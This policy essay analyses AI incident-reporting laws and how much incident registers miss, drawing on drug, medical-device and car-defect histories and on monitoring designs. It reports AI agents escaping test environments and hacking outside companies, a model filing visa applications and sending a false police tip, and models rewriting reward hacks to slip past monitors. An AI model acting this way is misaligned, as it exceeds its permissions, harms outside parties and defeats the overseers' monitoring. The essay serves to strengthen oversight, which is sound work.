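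Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must decide whether an event involved deception and shows increased catastrophic risk before this test requires a report, although officials need the report to judge those same questions. The developer also holds most of the evidence and has a clear interest in the answer.

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, which caused none of the four listed results. They add that the Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

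The Commission's guidance offers the most direct argument for treating the intrusion as reportable, since the agents plainly breached Hugging Face's security. The argument would be much weaker if an agent escaped from its test environment but found nothing to break into. Containment would have failed in the same way, but no outside company would have suffered a breach. Whether the event had to be reported could therefore depend on what the agent happened to find outside.

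*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers believe the Act does not apply to testing, because of its research exemption. One of the two models in the intrusion was unreleased. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no right to be told about the tests in which developers remove safeguards from their strongest models.

The AI Office has not accepted this limit. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked, among other things, how the companies secure their models and monitor their use. It has had enforcement powers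 only since August 2, so these cases may decide how far Article 55 extends.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how unclear the reporting threshold is. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that this event met the legal definition either, and suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad when OpenAI had just promised to disclose more. But a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report when it discovered another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

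So OpenAI reported a wiki full of agents' messages but filed no formal report on a security incident. Comparing companies by their number of reports would be a mistake, because a cautious company may have several while a less forthcoming one has none.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. Axios reported on October 9 that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had then told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that didn't report one.

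Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that within days, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

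They do contain a much broader definition than any of the laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Developers can report both to the agencies. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify as a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too.

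The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. If a malicious email made an AI office assistant leak a client's files, this would count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, even though the harm to the client would be the same. The task force's wider demand does cover hacks and jailbreaks.

For someone judging a clean record, the voluntary practices are useful mainly because they define terms a developer can use to describe that record. A company could truthfully say "We have had no critical safety incidents under SB 53" even if its agents broke out of containment every week. "We have had no control incidents or near misses, as the federal guidance defines them" would be a far stronger statement, and a developer that has searched its logs should be able to make it or explain why it can't.

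### Reading an empty register

Suppose a developer's systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year, and ten of them are severe enough to be reportable. The developer has a 0.2 probability of learning about each incident, and it reports every reportable incident it learns about. The register would then receive two reports on average, with a 0.8^10, or 11 percent, chance of receiving none. If the company's lawyers argue that half of the known reportable incidents fall below the threshold, and the company doesn't report those, the detection probability *d* falls to 0.1 and the chance of an empty register rises to 35 percent. The other 990 incidents would not appear in the register in either case.

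Raising the threshold usually raises *d*, because very severe events are hard to miss. An empty Californian register is excellent evidence that no frontier model has killed more than 50 people in a single disaster, but newspaper readers would already know that. Arnold and Llerena make this criticism of laws that require reports only after mass harm, because the government and the public learn little new from them.

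The deception category has the opposite problem. A model that evades its monitors may leave no victim to complain, so *d* depends entirely on the developer monitoring that the model has evaded. Even a case that the developer notices may not meet the test for catastrophic risk. An empty register is therefore weakest as evidence about deception, the only category that could have given an early warning.

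The state laws don't cover most everyday harms. The man on warfarin was seriously injured, but his bleed was not a catastrophe, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. Even a thousand separate bleeds like his would add nothing to the three state registers. His case comes closer to the European definition, which includes serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly. If his chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report the bleed to the AI Office, but only if it found out about it. The hospital that treated him would have no duty to report it under Article 55.

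Outsiders can't easily check what the registers contain. The Commission's spokespeople have confirmed or denied individual OpenAI filings when journalists asked, but those answers don't provide a total. California's first yearly summary should help, though its totals will need the same care. A total of zero could result from excellent safety, poor monitoring, or companies reading the definition as California's officials did for Hugging Face.

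GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Anyone relying on regulators' public notices in the summer of 2026 would have missed all of these incidents. Officials may have learned more from mandatory reports than the public did.

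### A deadline that starts with discovery

Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period begins when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. California's reporting period also begins at discovery. Under either law, the deadline doesn't apply to an incident the company hasn't discovered, even if the company never looked for it.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police were notified a few days later, in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline, had it applied, would have shortened only those few days.

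Reporting deadlines do help when a company already knows about an incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

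European law requires some monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems need a plan for monitoring them after sale, though the Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance on these plans. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, and the Code lists methods for doing so, such as watching public forums and software repositories. Hennis observes that such monitoring could have found the agents on the German wiki, but the Code makes it optional for signatories.

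A provider's duties become much stricter once it files an Article 73 report. It must investigate without delay, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These are good rules, but they apply only to incidents that somebody has already found.

A reporting duty can even discourage developers from looking for incidents. A developer that searches its old logs may find events it has to report, which then bring bad publicity and lawsuits, while a rival that doesn't search has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in laws that require a report only when a risk assessment finds something. Unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

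### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
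5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two changes would have given California a much clearer right to a report on Hugging Face. Independent investigation would also make the reports more useful. A form with only the date and a short summary would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack.

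Preserving data and tracing agents would make it possible to discover incidents late, as happened with Anthropic's January intrusion. But none of the seven recommendations, as listed, requires developers to search for incidents. A developer could keep every transcript for years and report all the near misses it knows about without ever reading the transcripts. An eighth rule could require a search on a set schedule, with a published estimate of how many incidents the search would miss, so that a report of no incidents would at least have a known *d*.

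Reports from developers alone would not be enough either. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In the warfarin case, the patient's daughter may be the only person who knows about both the chat and the bleed, and no mandatory scheme for developers would give her a way to report what happened.

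### Objections to broader duties

The most obvious objection is that if each of the tens of thousands of problematic acts Axios described led to a separate report, officials might overlook the few that mattered.

Aggregation would solve much of this. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise reports, file them periodically, and give rapid notice only of the most severe events. A company might report each quarter that its models tried to leave their test environment in 15,000 of a million runs and succeeded in three. That single line would include the total number of runs, which thousands of separate forms would omit. The company could then file full reports on the three successes.

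Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Code of Practice states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", but a court could still use the facts in the report.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit, returned in stages as they participate in good faith. The wording of the safe harbour matters because, if filing a report protected a company from liability for the harm itself, the government would get better information but victims would lose their claims against the company. A narrower rule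 could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue using the conversation, the medical records and anything else they can obtain. Some companies would still prefer not to report, so GovAI's proposal of a pilot seems sensible.

A safe harbour could also reward developers for searching for old incidents. The law could waive any penalty for not noticing an incident sooner if the developer found it through a search it started itself and reported it promptly. The waiver should not cover a company that knew about an incident and delayed reporting it.

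A report on how agents escaped from a test could teach others how to do it, and reports may also contain trade secrets. Strict confidentiality would limit both risks, but too much would keep reports from people who could act on them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting how widely officials can share companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, since a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on them. They want governments to share what they learn with allies and with companies that have the same vulnerable software. A public count of incidents by type and severity would reveal very little sensitive information.

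Cost is a weak objection to the present state laws, which cover only developers of frontier models. It would be a stronger objection if the reporting duty extended to everyone who builds or deploys an agent, as Matias and Zhang would like. They argue that thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. The wider duty would cover a three-person company that gives a cheap model access to a hospital's booking system, and a company that small can't afford a compliance department.

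Matias and Zhang propose building infrastructure that makes reporting easier. They also expect this to improve the data, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A small deployer might need only a short form. Europe already accepts an incomplete first report, and Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice while still dealing with the incident. These measures make it easier to report a known incident. Finding an unknown one may take much more work, and small deployers would probably need their model's developer to do part of it.

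## Learning from technologies whose clean records were wrong

AI incident reporting is too new for anyone to know how much it has missed. Some older technologies are more informative, because investigators later worked out which harms had occurred and why so few people had known about them. In each of the four cases below, something different hid the harm.

| | Therac-25 | Vioxx | DES | GM ignition switch |
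|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Radiation machine for cancer patients | Painkiller | Hormone given in pregnancy | Part in small cars |
| Exposure | 11 machines, used tens of thousands of times before the first overdose | About 107 million US prescriptions | 2 to 4 million pregnant women | About 2.6 million cars |
| What the record seemed to show | No overdoses since 1983 | An ordinary number of heart attacks | Healthy daughters | Cars that sometimes stalled |
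| What hid the harm | The manufacturer denied it and told users of no other cases | Heart attacks are common anyway | The cancers took many years to appear | Nobody connected the stalls with air bags that failed |
| Time to discovery | 10 months from the first overdose | 5 years from launch | 33 years from first use | 9 years after engineers identified the defect |
| What revealed it | A hospital physicist's experiments | Trials with comparison groups | A cluster of a very rare cancer | A lawsuit |
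| Estimated toll | 6 overdoses, 3 of them fatal | Tens of thousands of extra cases of serious heart disease in the US | About 1 in 750 exposed daughters got the cancer | 124 deaths and 275 injuries |

### Injuries that the manufacturer denied

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger than its electron mode did, and a turntable moved equipment into the beam's path to make it safe. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated overdose. Earlier models had hardware that prevented this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

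*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. In June 1985, a patient in Georgia told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the Therac-25 could have failed to spread its beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not.

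After a second overdose in Ontario that July, AECL blamed a faulty switch. It told American users to check the turntable but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. It claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a strange burn the following winter, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused it and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital had also heard AECL's safety claim, so its staff recorded the cause as unknown and stopped looking.

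In March 1986, AECL gave the same assurance to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where a man had felt something like an electric shock during treatment. Three weeks later, the machine burned another patient there. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had typed until the error came back. If an operator corrected the treatment mode quickly enough, the beam could start with the wrong settings. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

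Each hospital had seen only one or two unexplained injuries, while AECL had heard about several. If AECL had answered Yakima or Tyler honestly, the staff would probably have examined the machine again. American hospitals also had no duty to report such injuries at the time. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. With a detection probability *d* below 0.01, an empty FDA file would have been compatible with 300 or more events.

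The clean record before June 1985 was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Suppose the machines had given 30,000 treatments without a known overdose. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 10,000, even if every overdose would have been detected. If each of the 11 machines treated 30 patients a day, that rate would mean an overdose about every six weeks.

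An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault, but its hardware stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students were learning to use it. The blown fuses were near misses, but everyone took them for a nuisance. The Therac-20's clean record therefore gave no assurance that the same software was safe in a machine without that hardware.

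A different fault caused the sixth overdose, in January 1987. The software skipped its check of the turntable on every 256th pass through part of the program, and an operator happened to press a button at that moment. Even after six overdoses, AECL assumed in a new safety analysis that the software would fail once in 10,000 hours. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company justified this figure by the software's historical performance. A clean record would support the figure only if it covered 30,000 hours of operation in which somebody would have noticed any failure.

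### Extra heart attacks among ordinary ones

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999, mainly for arthritis. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and doctors prescribed it widely until Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

In studies of people who took this kind of painkiller, about 8 to 12 in every 1,000 had a heart attack each year. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would expect about one heart attack a year if the drug had no effect on the heart, and two if it doubled the risk. But even if it had no effect, about a quarter of such doctors would see two or more by chance. Neither the doctor nor the patients could have recognised the effect from their own experience, however carefully they kept records.

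Trials could reveal the heart risk from Vioxx because they compared groups of patients. In one published in 2000, patients on a high dose of Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, and nobody had shown that it could do that.

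In a later trial of 2,586 patients, 45 cardiovascular events occurred in the Vioxx group and 25 in the placebo group. If the groups were the same size and the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a pooled analysis of the manufacturer's trials, which found 52 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups.

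Medical records could also show the effect, but only when someone analysed a great many of them. Researchers from the FDA and the health plan Kaiser Permanente followed 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this general kind. They found 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, 68 of them in current users of Vioxx. The odds of such an event were 59 percent higher for Vioxx users than for users of a similar drug, Celebrex. If Celebrex was harmless, Vioxx had caused about 25 of the 68 cases, but no one could identify which ones.

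The same researchers estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range reflects uncertainty about how common heart attacks were without the drug, but not about the relative risks, which came from two of Merck's trials. The Californian data suggested smaller risks when the researchers compared Vioxx users with people who had stopped taking painkillers. Using those risks cuts the estimate to roughly 31,000 to 50,000. Both estimates are large, yet no doctor could have recognised the harm in a single patient.

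### Cancer in the next generation

Doctors began giving DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic form of oestrogen, to pregnant women in 1938 to prevent miscarriages. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report with a short history of the drug, gives the number of women treated as 2 to 4 million. In the 1960s, doctors found a rare vaginal cancer in a cluster of patients aged 15 to 22, although vaginal cancer mostly affects women over 50.

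In 1971, a study of eight young cancer patients found that the mothers of seven had taken DES. If one mother in 20 had taken the drug, which is probably too high, and it had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of at least seven of the eight having taken it would be about one in 170 million. A handful of cases was therefore enough to link DES to the cancer, whereas detecting the harm from Vioxx took trials with thousands of patients.

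If DES had caused the same number of extra breast cancers instead, the cluster would not have stood out. About one American woman in eight gets breast cancer, so one extra case in 750 women would raise the lifetime risk from 12.5 to about 12.6 percent. The mothers who took DES do have a modestly higher risk of breast cancer, but no one could have detected that from eight patients.

The harm was also hard to see because it took years to appear. In 1950, a manufacturer could have pointed to 12 years of use with no such cancers, but the oldest exposed daughters were only about 11. The cancer usually appears between the ages of 15 and 31, though doctors have seen cases as late as 55. Counting recent pregnancies as evidence of safety would have been a mistake, and so is counting recent conversations with a chatbot when its harms surface late.

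The case report puts the risk at one in 750 exposed daughters, while *Clear Cell Adenocarcinoma of Uterine Cervix* gives 1.6 in 1,000 up to the age of 39. If half the babies were girls, the first figure implies about 1,300 to 2,700 cancers, but nobody knows exactly how many women took the drug. The count may also be incomplete. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries to follow the generation born from 1947 to 1971 into later life. The cancer becomes more common with age in older generations too, so a case at 60 attracts far less suspicion than one at 17.

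### Information that nobody put together

General Motors (GM) put a faulty ignition switch in several small car models. Claims Journal's *GM Victim Compensation Fund Near Completion, Faulty Switches Blamed for 124 Deaths* (2015) explains that the switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the air bags. According to Huddleston (2014), GM's engineers identified the defect in 2005, but the company did not recall the cars until February 2014.

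The engineers who dealt with the complaints knew that the car stalled, but did not realise that the same fault could leave its passengers without air bags in a crash. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a GM review committee that included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle and were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another.

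Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a GM product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints about the ignition switch by driving round a company parking lot, and that lawyers failed to heed warnings about GM's liability. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes the Valukas investigation as saying that the switch problem went through "an astonishing number of committees". The investigation found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. An outside engineer working for a dead driver's family eventually made the connection by comparing switches from different years and finding that GM had quietly changed the part.

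The regulator had information too, because GM had sent it 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars by the end of 2013, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. The group campaigns for safer cars, and its figure presumably includes many crashes unrelated to the switch. But a pattern can go unnoticed even in a full official register if nobody analyses it.

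GM at first knew of 13 deaths. It then paid for a compensation fund, which invited claims from the public and eventually accepted 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to CNNMoney (2015). GM's first count was about a tenth of the fund's, but the fund used a looser test. Autoblog (2015) notes that the fund carried out no technical evaluations, and that another factor, such as drunk driving or an unfastened seat belt, may have contributed to 61 percent of the eligible claims. The fund received 4,342 claims, about 11 for each one it accepted. A public appeal for AI incidents could also draw many reports, and someone would have to sort through them.

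### How many drug reactions get reported

Medicine has the best evidence on how many harms a voluntary reporting system misses. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. If only 6 percent are reported (*d* = 0.06), about 50 reactions could occur without a single report.

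The median conceals a very wide range, even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites these figures:

| Reaction | Patients | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, across Canada | 674 episodes in six years | 4% |
| Anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials, Australia | 80 | 47.5% |
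| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% |

The Canadian figure covers the whole country, while at least one of the Australian figures comes from a single centre whose staff may have been unusually diligent. Severity doesn't guarantee that a reaction will be reported. Nobody could overlook toxic epidermal necrolysis, yet 96 percent of the Canadian episodes went unreported.

Under-reporting may exceed 94 percent for some harms. Researchers could calculate the rates in Hazell and Shakir's review only because somebody had counted the reactions another way, such as by monitoring a hospital's patients. People already knew about, suspected or expected those reactions. Before the trials, few doctors would have suspected Vioxx when a 70-year-old patient had a heart attack, so *d* for those heart attacks was probably far below 0.06.

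Most research on the underreporting of adverse drug reactions concerns health professionals, who have training and a form to fill in. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on why patients don't report reactions. Patients are a closer parallel to chatbot users, who usually have no professional supervising them. But the 94 percent underreporting rate for medicines can't simply be applied to AI, because chatbots, unlike medicines, keep transcripts, and most people don't know where to report a chatbot's bad advice.

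### Four failures do not give a failure rate

A defender of an AI system's record could object that all four cases were included because the record was wrong. Machines that harmed no one don't become the subject of famous investigations. Textbooks could contain the same four cases whether 40 percent of clean records were false or only 0.4 percent.

This objection is correct, and it rules out arguing that a chatbot is probably dangerous because Vioxx once looked safe. To estimate how often clean records turn out to be wrong, researchers would need to list technologies that had clean records on some past date, choose them without regard to what happened next, and follow them all up equally carefully. The four cases also can't show how long harms usually take to discover, because they exclude any harm that was never discovered.

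These cases can still refute general claims that a harm would have come to light. If a developer argues that a serious harm could not have stayed hidden with so many users, Vioxx is a counterexample, because the doctors who wrote its 107 million prescriptions did not notice the heart attacks it was causing. The developer would have to explain why this harm would be easier to notice. That should be simple for an attack that shut down a hospital's computers, but not for a slight rise in self-harm among users.

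AI failures may be easier to reconstruct than failures of these technologies. The printer that should have recorded the first Therac-25 patient's treatment was switched off, whereas an AI developer may have a full transcript of what its model did. But AECL, which made the Therac-25, had only 11 machines to monitor, all doing the same job, while AI models are used far more widely and for many different tasks.

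### Clean records that held up

American submarines have a clean record that deserves considerable trust. The US Navy created the SUBSAFE safety programme after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that the Navy had previously lost one submarine every three years on average, but lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. At the old rate, it would have expected to lose 18, and the chance of losing none would have been about one in 66 million.

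Detection is hardly in doubt here, because a navy notices when it loses a submarine. The record still depends on which submarines count. It excludes the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, because that submarine had not received SUBSAFE certification. The whole improvement also can't be attributed to the programme, since submarines changed in many other ways over half a century. The record supports a claim about lost submarines, but claims about collisions or crew injuries would need different data.

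The repaired Therac-25 is a more modest example. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's 1995 account of the accidents, notes that nobody had reported another accident since the final corrections. There were still only a few machines. But their users now held meetings, knew what a radiation overdose looked like and no longer believed one was impossible. This made *d* much higher than in 1985, so the lack of reported accidents was better evidence of safety than it had been then.

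Many people worried that mobile phones caused brain tumours, but the phones have passed a test that would probably have exposed a serious harm. In 2011, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed their radio waves as possibly carcinogenic. A 2024 review commissioned by the organisation found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used one for ten years or more. Researchers had compared users with non-users instead of waiting for complaints. Brain cancer rates have also stayed roughly level in countries with good registries, even as phones became almost universal.

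A very small increase in risk might not show up in those figures, and a cancer that takes 40 years to develop might not either. But cancer registries record brain tumours whether or not anyone suspects that a phone caused them.

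## Building surveillance that makes operating data count as evidence

Cancer registries helped answer whether mobile phones cause cancer because they already existed, covered whole populations, and recorded cases whether or not anyone blamed a phone. This is close to what epidemiologists call active surveillance, which means searching a defined population for harms on a set plan. Most of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from passive surveillance, which means waiting for people to report harms. An active system for AI would need nine steps, each of which can fail in a way an assessor can check.

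| Step | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and the unit of exposure | Harms left off the list go unmeasured | Reviewers disagree about which cases count |
| 2. Count the relevant use | Developers have to share usage figures | A check by hand changes the count sharply |
| 3. Keep records long enough | Storage and privacy risk | Nobody can find the record of a known case |
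| 4. Read random samples as well as flagged cases | Reviewing time | Random samples contain harms that the filters never flag |
| 5. Plant test cases | Skilled people to write them | Real incidents get past monitors that catch every planted one |
| 6. Link use to outcomes | Consent, and years of follow-up | Injuries that members report are missing from the linked data |
| 7. Collect near misses in confidence | Less public accountability | Reports dry up while use grows |
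| 8. Give outsiders access | Staff time and trade secrets | The developer refuses requests or withholds findings |
| 9. Fix in advance what would count against safety | Less room to explain a bad result away | The threshold moves after the results arrive |

### Defining the harm and counting the use

"Harm from medical advice" is too vague to count. For the man on warfarin, one usable definition is "an answer telling a user on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe", which a reviewer can find in transcripts. The unit of exposure is then a conversation that mentions both drugs. Another definition is "a hospital admission for bleeding within 30 days of such an answer", which requires hospital records.

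Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with a few severe, narrowly defined events, because broad criteria bring officials too many trivial reports. But a narrow list leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Reviewers could therefore read part of each sample without a list, asking only whether anything in it could hurt someone.

Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without base rates, such as how often people use a model for a given purpose. A developer can estimate a base rate even with an imperfect classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 1.2 million of a billion conversations as being about medicines. Reviewers check 1,000 of those and find that 750 are. They also check 100,000 of the remaining conversations and find 20 that the classifier missed. The estimate is then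 900,000 correctly labelled conversations plus about 200,000 missed ones, or 1.1 million. Without the second check, the estimate would leave out almost a fifth of the relevant conversations.

Records have to last at least as long as the harm takes to surface. Keeping everything for years would be a serious privacy risk, but a developer could keep a random 1 percent under tight security and delete the rest as usual. From a billion conversations, that would leave ten million. If someone discovers two years later that one answer in 100,000 was dangerous in an unforeseen way, the sample will contain about 100 examples. If the rate was one in ten million, it will contain about one example, which is too few to study.

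The records also have to be complete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion were missing about 10 percent of the agents' activity because test environments had reset or stopped early. A developer can test its archive by taking 50 complaints from the past two years and checking how many of the original conversations it can still find.

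### Random audits

Reviewing flagged conversations is the cheapest way to find harms that the filters recognise, but only a random sample supports a bound on the overall rate. Suppose a developer draws 3 million conversations at random, its review catches 80 percent of harmful ones, and it finds none. By the rule of three, the rate of harm is at most

3 / (3,000,000 × 0.8) = 1.25 per million

with 95 percent confidence. That would still allow 1,250 harmful conversations in every billion.

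At two minutes per conversation, people would need 100,000 hours to read the whole sample. If a model read it first and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless conversations, people would spend about 100 hours reading about 3,000 false flags. The 80 percent then has to apply to the model and the people together, since either can miss a case.

A random sample is inefficient for detecting a harm confined to one kind of use. If about one conversation in a thousand concerns medicines, the 3 million include only about 3,000 of them, and finding no dangerous medical advice would bound its rate in those conversations at only one in 800. The developer could instead sample 300,000 conversations that its classifier has labelled as medical. If three quarters of the labels are right, finding no dangerous advice would give a bound of one in 60,000. That bound applies only to medical conversations that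 the classifier detects, so the developer still needs the general sample to cover the others.

### Measuring detection with planted cases

The most direct way to estimate a figure like the audit's 80 percent is to insert test cases whose answers the testers know, without telling the reviewers which cases are tests, and count how many reach the incident record.

Suppose testers plant 100 harmful conversations and the system finds 62. The best estimate of the detection probability *d* is 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.71. If these results came from the audit above, a cautious assessor would replace 0.8 with the interval's lower end, 0.52, and the bound would rise from 1.25 to about 1.9 per million. Planting 400 conversations and finding the same share would narrow the interval to between 0.57 and 0.67.

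It also helps to record the stage at which each of the other 38 was missed. If the monitor flagged 90 of the 100, an automatic filter passed 70 of those to people, and the people recognised 62, the filter is the weakest stage and the developer should fix it first.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use planted cases to test how well they monitor their internal agents. They build transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take and check whether the monitors flag them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains why the published results don't yield *d*. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flag independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

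Detection also depends heavily on what happens after a transcript is flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents a week, and that people read about 50 of them. If staff chose those 50 at random, a flagged case would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Automated filters choose them, so a serious case presumably has a much better chance, but outsiders can't tell how much better. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic itself has not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human-review stages.

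GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model output they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making the planted attacks resemble real ones, which is the hardest part.

Planted cases are probably easier to find than real ones. The people who write them can include only harms they have imagined, and the filters are usually designed around the same harms. A planted case also tends to put the whole harm into one transcript, while a real one may be spread over three months of ordinary-looking chats. Engineers may also have adjusted the monitor until it caught the planted cases, as could have happened with Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts.

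Real offenders also adapt to avoid detection. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks (tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task), the monitors reliably caught around 90 percent. Anthropic then gave a model access to the monitor's reasoning and had it repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks, after which around 40 percent of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hard, and it may be right, but the experiment shows how far a high detection rate can fall when a model is trying to evade the monitor.

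An assessor can allow for this by estimating what share of real cases resemble the planted ones. If a quarter of real cases are of a kind the monitor can't detect, *d* for real cases is 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.47. Planting more cases of the same kinds would not reveal that share, but incidents that came to light some other way could help, as could cases written by outsiders who have not seen the monitor.

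### Linking use to outcomes

Counting injuries as well as dangerous answers requires data on outcomes, and medicine has two working models for connecting exposure to what happens next.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several large health care organisations, has linked vaccination records to later diagnoses since 1990. Its researchers found that toddlers given a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice as many seizures with fever 7 to 10 days later as toddlers given two separate injections. That was one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. About 83,000 children in the study had the combined vaccine, which implies roughly 36 extra seizures, and as with Vioxx, no single doctor could have seen the pattern.

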